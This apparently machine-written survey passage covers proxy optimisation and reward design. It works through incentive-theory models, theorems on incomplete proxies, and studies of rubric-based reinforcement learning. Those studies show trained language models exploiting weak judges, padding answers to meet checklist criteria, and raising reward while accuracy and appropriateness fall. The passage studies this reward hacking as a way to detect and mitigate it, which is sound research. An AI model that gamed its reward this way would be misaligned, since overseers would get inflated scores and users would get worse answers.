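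Suppose an agent puts effort a₁, a₂ and a₃ into three tasks. Each unit of effort on any task raises the goal by 1, so the goal's list of benefits is (1, 1, 1). The agent's cost is ½(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²). Each measure has its own list of sensitivities. For example, a measure with sensitivities (0, 1, 1) rises by 1 with each unit of effort on task two or three and doesn't respond to effort on task one.

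The designer puts a weight on each measure and pays the agent the weighted total. The agent increases effort on each task until the cost of one more unit equals the extra pay. With this cost function, the agent's effort equals the weighted sum of the measures' sensitivity lists. The designer can therefore induce only efforts in the *span* of those lists, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The best choice is the point in the span nearest to (1, 1, 1).

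| Measures | Effort they induce at the best weights | Benefit | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) and an exact copy | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best possible surplus is 1.5. Even a hundred measures of only the first two tasks would not raise the surplus above 1. Adding the coarse measure, with sensitivities (0, 1, 1), raises it to 1.5, although that measure can't distinguish the second task from the third. The separate measure of the second task then becomes unnecessary, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) add up to (1, 1, 1). A single measure with sensitivities (1, 1, 1) would also be enough.

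A new measure only needs to respond to the missing task to some degree, even if the proportion is wrong. For example, (0, 3, 1) responds mostly to task two, but the designer can correct for this by giving the measure of task two a weight of −2. If a feature is unmeasurable, every list has a zero in that position, so every weighted combination of them does too.

Noise reduces the benefit of the coarse measure. Let v be the variance of its noise multiplied by the agent's risk aversion, and suppose that the other two measures are exact. The coarse measure then adds 0.5/(1 + v) to the surplus, instead of 0.5. The total surplus is 1.25 with v = 1 and 1.1 with v = 4. The gain never reaches zero, which fits Holmström's 1979 principle that an extra signal is valuable whenever it carries information about the agent's actions that the existing signals lack. A policy in training isn't risk-averse, but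 noise in a proxy still does harm through regressional error.

A measure can also respond to things that have no value. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which pressed branch managers hard to sell more products to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in only about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

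In the geometric model, let the goal be (1, 0) and the measure (1, 1), where the second task is manipulation. The best weight is 0.5, which gives a surplus of 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. A second measure that responds only to manipulation, such as a count of accounts with no activity, would restore the full surplus of 0.5 if the designer gave it a weight of −1 and raised the first weight to 1. Adding a proxy can therefore correct a distorted measure as well as an incomplete one, as long as someone can measure the distortion.

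Budde applies this to the *balanced scorecard*, a management system that combines financial and non-financial measures. He calls a set of measures balanced if the agent can't change one without changing either another measure or the goal. The pair (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) passes this test, but the pair (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) fails because the agent can move a unit of effort from task three to task one, which raises the first score without changing the second score or the goal.

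If a balanced set has no redundant measures, a simple weighted formula can induce the ideal effort. Dropping any measure, perhaps because a court could not verify it, makes this impossible. Balance is a demanding condition because it requires the goal to be a weighted sum of the measures, and even a set of many varied measures can fail it.

### Optimising an incomplete proxy without limit

An employee who neglects a task usually does too little of it, but a powerful optimiser can also take resources away from things that were going well. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser that does this.

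The designer's goal is utility, which rises with each of several features of the world. A resource constraint limits how high the features can all go together, and each feature has a minimum value. The designer gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the machine changes the world to push the proxy toward the highest value the constraint allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every feature outside the proxy ends at its floor. If some omitted feature were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled there.

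In one example of the model, a system recommends content to users. The designer's goal is the sum of four values, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four values to sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

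Suppose each feature has a floor of zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 4, diversity at 6 and well-being at 5.66. The squares sum to 100, and the goal is 19.7. If the proxy is the sum of some of the features, full optimisation divides the whole budget equally among those features and reduces the rest to zero. The goal ends at 10 with one feature in the proxy, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Even a proxy that includes three of the four features leaves the goal lower than at the start.

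The result depends on how good the starting point was. With revenue and engagement at 1, diversity at 9 and well-being at 4.12, the goal would start at 15.1, and fully optimising three features would improve it. An incomplete proxy is most dangerous when the system is already reasonably balanced.

In this example, the floor at zero limits the loss. The second theorem describes when the loss can be arbitrarily large. In another example, four features start at zero, and their exponentials can sum to at most 4. The goal is again the sum of the features, which starts at zero, the highest total the constraint allows. If the proxy includes only three features, lowering the fourth lets each of the others rise to at most ln(4/3), about 0.29. Together they gain at most 0.86, while the fourth falls to its floor.

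| Features in the proxy | Goal in the recommender example (start: 19.7) | Goal with exponentials, floor of −10 (start: 0) | Goal with exponentials, floor of −100 (start: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −28.6 | −298.6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −18.6 | −198.6 |
| 3 | 17.3 | −9.1 | −99.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Each added proxy does help, but the last omitted feature is still enough to cause an enormous loss.

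The theorem applies when, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. Compactness guarantees that one of these states has the highest proxy score among them. But from that state, the machine can get a higher score by lowering an omitted feature and raising a proxy feature. If the omitted feature's floor is low enough to allow this move, the highest proxy scores lie outside the set. This argument works for any proxy that leaves out at least one feature and rises with each feature it includes.

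The condition is also necessary for such a general guarantee. Suppose the goal is the total money in two bank accounts, the total can't exceed a fixed sum, and transfers are free. A proxy that counts only one account would lead the machine to drain the other without limit, but the total need not change. Utility is lost when each further trade of one feature for another is worse than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this happens, for instance, when each further increase in a feature brings less utility per unit of resources. Many goals probably have this property, since people rarely want unlimited amounts of one thing at the expense of everything else.

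### How far the assumptions hold

Full optimisation is a strong assumption. In the recommender example with two features in the proxy, suppose the system raises revenue and engagement equally and takes resources from diversity and well-being in proportion to their size. As the proxy rises from its starting value of 8 to 10, the goal improves slightly, from 19.7 to 20. The goal then falls, dropping below its starting value once the proxy passes about 11.7 and reaching 14.1 when the proxy peaks, also at 14.1. Stopping early would avoid the loss, but the system can't tell from the proxy when to stop.

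A different route can do harm from the first step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a wasteful machine might destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. (They also prove that updating the proxy can help if the machine wastes nothing, under conditions that a later section covers.)

The designer could also forbid changes to the omitted features. If the system must hold well-being at 5.66 while it optimises the other three features, the goal rises from 19.7 to 19.9, and every gain in the proxy is a gain in the goal. But the system needs a way to avoid affecting features that nobody has listed. The KL penalty used in language model training is a crude substitute, because it also limits improvements.

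The models also assume that features compete, but sometimes they rise together. Careful reasoning, for example, can make an answer both more accurate and easier to check. In the three-task example, suppose that the measures cover tasks one and two, and add a term of −½a₁a₃ to the agent's cost, so that work on task one makes task three easier. Rewarding the first two tasks now achieves a surplus of 2 out of a possible 2.5, or 80%, compared with 67% when the tasks were independent. The best weight on task one rises from 1 to 1.5, because the reward now has to motivate task three as well. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* extends the geometric index to more general cost functions with such interactions. Which features rise together has to be determined empirically, and the link may weaken under pressure if the agent finds a way to raise the measured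 feature alone.

The outcome changes most when the agent optimises the true goal as well as the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine optimises only the proxy. If it instead optimises an equal mixture of the two, the true goal ends at 19.4 rather than 17.3 in the recommender example with three features in the proxy. In the example with exponentials, it ends at −0.16, however low the floor is. Even if the true goal makes up only 1% of the mixture, the loss in the exponential example is about 3.5 and no longer depends on the floor.

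This suggests that the loss is unlimited only if the agent's objective gives the omitted feature no weight. That is encouraging for language models, which learn a good deal about what people value before any reward training. But the calculation assumes that the weight is fixed, and training on the proxy might reduce it.

Another recent result also softens the general warning. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, however small a discrepancy is allowed between proxy and goal, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic to optimise. This is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which shows that every incomplete proxy meeting its conditions fails. The catastrophic proxy in the 2026 proof is artificial, and the paper predicts that most natural proxies will do well if they have to match the goal closely.

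### Whether tools make the problem worse

AI agents now use many tools, such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. Wang and Huang (2026) claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that reward hacking must grow "without bound" as an agent gains tools, because the share of quality that anyone evaluates shrinks towards zero.

In a version of the multi-task model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N features, and the evaluation covers K of them. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent's behaviour depends on the reward rather than the true goal. Every uncovered feature provably gets no more effort than it would under the ideal division, and in ordinary cases it gets strictly less.

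For example, take two equally valuable features, let quality be the square root of effort, and set λ to 0.5. If the evaluation covers only one feature, with a reward weight equal to its true value, that feature gets 80% of the effort and the other gets 20%. An even split would be ideal, and total quality is about 5% lower than it would be under that split. The proof compares the agent with an ideal agent that has the same resources, so it doesn't imply that the uncovered feature declines over time. With 2.5 times the budget, the agent would put as much effort into that feature as an even split of the original budget would.

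Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index to predict which features will get too little effort. For a covered feature with reward weight r and true value w, the index is λr/w + (1 − λ), and for an uncovered one it is 1 − λ. Whether a feature gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other features, so Wang and Huang are wrong to state that a covered feature gets too little whenever its index is below 1. In the example above, lowering the reward weight to 0.9 gives the covered feature an index of 0.95, yet it still gets 78% of the effort. When features are equally valuable, as they are here, the index ranks them correctly, so a developer can use it to decide where to look first.

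The claim about tools also assumes that each tool adds at least one new feature of quality, such as whether the agent uses it correctly, and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the next. The number of features therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of features it covers falls towards zero. This part of the argument is sound, given the assumptions.

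It doesn't follow that the loss grows. Wang and Huang's proof assumes that lower coverage means more distortion, but their earlier result shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. Suppose that every pair of tools adds a feature, that all features are equally valuable, and that the evaluation covers five features per tool. Keep λ at 0.5 and quality as the square root of effort. The loss then depends on what happens to the strength of the reward:

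| Tools | Features | Share covered | Loss if each covered feature keeps the same reward | Loss if the total reward stays in proportion to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 44.7% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

If the reward for each covered feature stays the same, the loss peaks at 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of the features, then shrinks as coverage falls further. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, the agent's remaining concern for the goal guides nearly all of its effort. If the developer concentrates the same total reward on an ever smaller share of the features, the loss approaches 100%. Training methods that rescale rewards to a standard size are probably closer to this second case, so the concern about tools may be justified even though the proof doesn't establish it. The calculation is consistent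 with Holmström and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward when much of the work is unmeasured.

Counting features is a poor way to measure loss. Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how the analyst divides quality into features, and that effort on a covered feature can improve a related uncovered one. Thousands of unmeasured interactions between tools might matter less than one unmeasured safety problem. Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator, but the goal in their model is a single number, and a reward equal to it would cause no distortion. In the three-task example, one measure with sensitivities (1, 1, 1) was enough.

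When an agent books travel, a single check that the right ticket was booked at the right price can catch mistakes in the search, calendar and payment tools, and many mistakes in passing information between them. But that check would miss other problems, such as the agent disclosing the customer's passport number. Adding a check for such disclosures might do more good than testing hundreds of pairs of tools.

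Wang and Huang suggest giving the same base model progressively larger sets of tools and measuring how it performs on qualities that the evaluation leaves out. This experiment could settle part of the question.

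## Scoring separate qualities with rubrics, weights and limits

A good answer from a language model has several features, such as accuracy, completeness and brevity. Developers often score these separately, but reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so they have to choose a rule for combining the scores. That rule determines which scored features a policy can trade for others, but it has much less influence on features that nobody scores.

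### How a rubric becomes a reward

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, often written for one particular prompt. A judge reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Things the answer should do have positive weights, and things it should avoid have negative ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, compute the reward as

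R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|.

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and Σ over all of them. The reward is always between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user reports chest pain. The rubric gives 5 for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining possible causes, 2 for plain language and −2 for recommending an unnecessary test. One answer explains the causes in plain language and recommends no test, but never mentions an ambulance. Its reward is (3 + 2 + 2)/12, or 0.58. Another answer only advises calling an ambulance, in jargon, for a reward of (5 + 2)/12, also 0.58.

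In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

### What a policy can trade away under each rule

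Suppose a judge scores four answers to a medical question from 0 to 10 for accuracy and completeness. Users also care about conciseness, but the reward doesn't include it.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness (unscored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 3 |

If the three qualities matter equally, A is the best answer. It totals 20 points, compared with 16 for B and 15 each for C and D, but none of the usual rules singles it out.

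| Rule | Preferred answer | What the policy can give up, besides conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | B | Either score, for a larger gain in the other |
| Sum after normalising each score separately | C | Either score, at a rate that depends on how much the answers vary |
| Lowest of the two scores | C | Anything above the lower score |
| Both scores must be at least 5 | A, C and D tie | Anything above 5 |
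| Highest completeness, with accuracy at least 5 | D | Accuracy above 5 |

**Weighted sums.** B has the highest sum because its 10 for completeness makes up for its 3 for accuracy. Weights can help, since doubling the weight on accuracy would make C the winner. But a weighted sum always lets a gain in one quality offset some loss in another, and *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training treats answers with the same total identically, however different their qualities. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) adds that a sum can hide one critically low score behind several mildly good ones, and that it keeps rewarding improvements in scores that are already satisfactory.

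When a reward adds together points for separate qualities, training tends to favour whichever points are easiest to earn. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training AI agents, describes a reward that added points for good behaviour, such as grounding answers in evidence and avoiding redundant steps, to points for correctness. The agent received the behaviour points even when its answer was wrong, and they were often easier to earn than the points for correctness.

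A similar problem arises when one criterion depends on another. An answer that recommends the wrong drug can still earn points for explaining the dose clearly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the flat list of criteria with a graph of how they depend on one another.

Weights may also have a different effect from the one the designer intended. Some judges give each criterion a continuous score that reflects their confidence. If this score averages −10 for answers that fail a clear criterion and +10 for those that meet it, but only −1 and +1 for a vague criterion, then with equal weights the clear criterion counts ten times as much. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that capping how much any criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers worked better than rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same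 gap between passing and failing answers. For one judge, rescaling reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true labels to do it. Part of the reason is that stretching a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors.

**Separate normalisation.** *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards up. An answer's total is Σ (rₖ − mₖ)/sₖ, where rₖ is its reward on quality k, and mₖ and sₖ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that quality. The method then normalises the totals across the training batch to keep their scale stable. In the example, completeness varies about 1.5 times as much as accuracy, so one point of accuracy counts about 1.5 times as much as one point of completeness, which is enough to give C the highest total.

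The method also keeps information that ordinary GRPO discards. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the policy writes two answers. If one answer earns neither reward, GRPO turns the totals into −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. Separate normalisation gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better answer earns both, so that answer is reinforced more strongly. The two rewards still cancel out if every answer earns exactly one of them, because their normalised values are then exact opposites.

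GDPO generally outperformed GRPO in experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, but training still favoured easy rewards. In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Under both methods, a small model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. For a larger model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only cutting it to 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

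Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers, so that the policy could no longer earn it with short wrong ones. With GDPO, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

If the reward equals **the lower of the two scores**, B's high completeness can't compensate for its poor accuracy. But improving the higher score then earns nothing, and one mistaken low score determines the whole reward. The utility-inspired paper takes a softer approach, in which gains below an acceptable level count for more than gains above it.

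A stricter rule rewards an answer only if it meets every criterion. With ten criteria, each met independently with probability 0.8, only about 11% of answers pass. In about 40% of groups of eight answers, none passes, so all eight get the same reward and provide no training signal for GRPO.

Developers therefore usually apply the strict rule to only a few criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise it is a weighted sum. The full method beat training on answer correctness alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 tests of image understanding, but the zero-reward rule was only one of several changes. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall instead cancels all credit for the answer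 and the positive criteria.

**Limits on some scores.** In constrained training, the policy maximises one score while keeping others within limits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The policy maximises average helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping average harm at or below a limit τ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for some rewards and maximises a weighted sum of the rest.

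A limit on average harm still allows a very harmful answer if enough other answers are harmless. For example, if the limit τ is 1, one answer can have a harm score of 10 as long as nine others score 0. Some later methods require high statistical confidence that the limit holds, and others constrain the whole distribution of harm scores.

Developers can also limit the reward itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. They first find the reward level beyond which a higher reward no longer means better answers, then train the policy to reach that level while staying close to the starting model. This avoids the worst of the Goodhart failure, but finding the level requires a trusted measure of quality.

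Companies that test website changes on a random sample of users have a similar device, called a *guardrail metric*. They launch a change that improves a success metric, such as sales, only if it doesn't do too much harm to guardrails such as loading time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends two tests for each guardrail. A change should launch only if the first test shows that the guardrail hasn't worsened by more than a set margin and the second doesn't show that it has worsened at all. The second test protects against a margin that is too generous. Without it, ten changes that each make pages 0.9% slower could all pass a 1% margin and together make them about 9% slower.

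Lowering C's conciseness from 3 to 0 would not change the result under any of these rules, because they use only accuracy and completeness. A combining rule can affect an unscored quality only indirectly, by changing which kinds of answer earn points.

### When the judge credits criteria that the answer fails

Rubric rewards can fail because the judge applies the rubric badly or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two failures separately.

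They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions from datasets with a rubric for each prompt. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the training judge's reward and the panel's had to come from the grading.

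Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members marked as not met.

| Subject | Rejected by the whole panel, weak judge | Rejected by the whole panel, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

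In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The score on HealthBench, an external set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.316. Rejected credits grew in the same way under the weak judge for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not confined to the smallest model.

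Most of the mistakes were simple. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the answer satisfied only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on roughly the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

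These percentages do not directly measure how much the policy had learned to exploit the judge, because a judge that makes random mistakes will credit some unmet criteria at every checkpoint even if the policy isn't changing. The rise under the weak judge, together with the stalled panel reward, is better evidence of reward hacking than the percentage at any one checkpoint. The steady 15–21% under the strong judge is harder to interpret. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, that judge agreed with the experts about as well as each panel member did, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct.

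Better judges therefore help a lot with this failure. The study also proposes a warning sign that needs no panel, called the self-internalization gap. The other failure persists even when the grading is good.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues next compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those from the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without it.

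The two verdicts often conflicted on the same prompt. On 432 prompts, a majority reached a decision both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, the majority preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it.

The judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
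| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weights may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what they asked the judge to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or forbid some fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

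A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not as easily every way it could be padded, misleading or subtly wrong. Training therefore rewarded the policy for adding material but did little to reward checking or trimming it. As answers to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to make more incorrect claims. The proportion of claims that were incorrect showed almost no such link, which suggests that the extra errors came mostly from making more claims.

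Conciseness here is largely left out of the score rather than hard to measure, since even a word count would reflect it. Factual correctness is harder to measure, because the judge has to know whether each claim is true.

The reversal was smaller with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. On HealthBench's prompts, the trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, although conciseness still fell by 1.38. The prompts differed as well as the rubrics, so the smaller reversal may not be due to the balance of weights.

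The researchers acknowledge several limits. The panel consists of language models, which may make the same errors as the training judges. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much chance affected training. They also found only a correlation between presence criteria and worse answers, and did not test the link by changing the rubrics.

Another reason for caution about the 78.4% is that the judges without a rubric still had instructions. Their prompt listed the qualities to rate and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable view of medical advice, but it probably made the reversal larger. A user who wanted an exhaustive list might have preferred the trained model more often.

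### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a similar reversal and argued that the main fault lies in adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* was the score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* was the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

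Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, which was no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

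A remedy called ProRubric sorts the 20 to 30 criteria in a typical checklist into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a dimension's weight only if it meets all of that dimension's criteria. Each dimension also has a *failure clause*, which specifies a fault that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. A language model writes the dimensions once, before training.

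Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the policy makes the right emergency decision 30% of the time but meets each of four easy criteria 90% of the time. Under a sum, a rise of 10 percentage points on any criterion adds 0.01 to the expected reward. Now suppose these five criteria form one dimension, which earns its weight of 0.5 only when all five are met, and the policy meets them independently. The same rise adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.011, for an easy criterion. For the emergency decision it adds three times as much, 0.5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.033.

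The medical results are averages over three training runs for each reward:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
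| ProRubric, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so how the criteria are combined matters. Answer length and the weight of critical criteria explained little of the loss. Limiting length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria left it at 25.3. A strong KL penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but eliminated most of the gain in coverage.

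The results also support Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed what the rubrics left out. The extra criterion measured whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within scope and suited the user. Adding it recovered 8.2 points under the ordinary sum, compared with 10.8 from ProRubric. Using both recovered 17.1, so the gains from covering an omitted feature and changing the combining rule seem largely separate. The extra criterion closely resembles the physicians' test, so its benefit may be smaller for other qualities, but it did not reduce coverage.

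ProRubric guarantees nothing for qualities that nobody lists. In the paper's words, "Conjunction acts only on what the criteria name." A failure clause can cover an omitted feature only if someone has thought of the fault and written it down. Appropriateness was not in the rubric, and it improved indirectly because scattered details earned less reward. The improvement is also incomplete. The dimension scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total, and answers averaged 9,800 characters after training, compared with 3,000 before.

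The effect also depended on the subject. On a common test of appropriateness, training with a weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered about 3 points, while the rewritten dimensions recovered 7.5, so wording seems to matter more there.

Language models produced all these scores. The main judge's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a standard measure, slightly below the 0.65 between physicians. Judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether the ProRubric model was better than the untrained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model in about two-thirds of the medical comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of those it decided.

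### Balancing the dimensions of a rubric

A rubric can include a quality but give it too little influence. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (October 2026), Xia, Xu and Shi sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. During ordinary training on a weighted sum, the total reward kept rising while the communication score stagnated. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up about a third of the communication dimension's weight, fell steadily.

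The first method, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), adapts GDPO to rubrics. It normalises each dimension's score within the group of answers and gives every dimension in the prompt's rubric equal weight. Facts and style then count equally, even if the rubric puts nine-tenths of its weight on facts and one-tenth on style. This protects a neglected dimension, but it is a mistake if the designer chose the weights to reflect importance.

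Averaged over the last third of training, scores improved on all four tests:

| Test | Weighted sum | FRDA |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.7 |

The total rubric reward was almost the same under both methods, so the gains did not come simply from slower training. Conciseness also held up better, and final chat answers were 13% shorter. On the medical rubrics, which were already more balanced, FRDA did no better than dropping criteria at random. The nine-point gain on GPQA Diamond needs some caution, because the test has only 198 questions and its scores varied by several points between training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

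Without normalisation, averaging the dimensions equally reduced the chat score to 64.8, below the weighted sum's score, because dimensions with widely varying scores dominated the average.

FRDA protects only the qualities listed in the rubric. It helped conciseness because some criteria already covered that quality, and Xia and colleagues say that balancing cannot recover a dimension missing from the rubric. Their other method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), tries to fill such gaps with a reward model trained on people's overall preferences, because people who compare two answers can respond to qualities that no rubric writer listed.

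RSDC first removes the part of the preference score that the rubric already predicts. In a simplified case with one rubric dimension, suppose the normalised rubric score r and the normalised preference score p have a correlation of 0.6. The remaining component is (p − 0.6r)/0.8. An answer one standard deviation above average on both scores gets 0.5 from this component, while an answer with the same preference score but an average rubric score gets 1.25.

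On the chat test, RSDC scored 79.6, compared with 67.4 for the weighted rubric sum. Most of that gain came from the preference model, which scored 77.1 without any rubric. Adding the preference and rubric rewards together gave 78.1.

The extra 1.5 points may come from the weighting rather than from filling gaps in the rubric. RSDC is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the correlations. In the simplified case, averaging r with the new component gives 0.125r + 0.625p, so the preference score has five times the weight of the rubric score. If the correlation were 0.8, the rubric score would have a negative weight. Comparing RSDC with other fixed weights would show whether the correlation-based weights have an advantage.

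RSDC can protect an unlisted quality only if the preference model responds to it. Preference models have their own faults, such as the bias toward long answers and lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Xia and colleagues tested RSDC only on chat because they had no suitable preference models for science or medicine, where ordinary users may find a missing criterion hardest to notice.

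## Keeping the agent unsure which proxy will count

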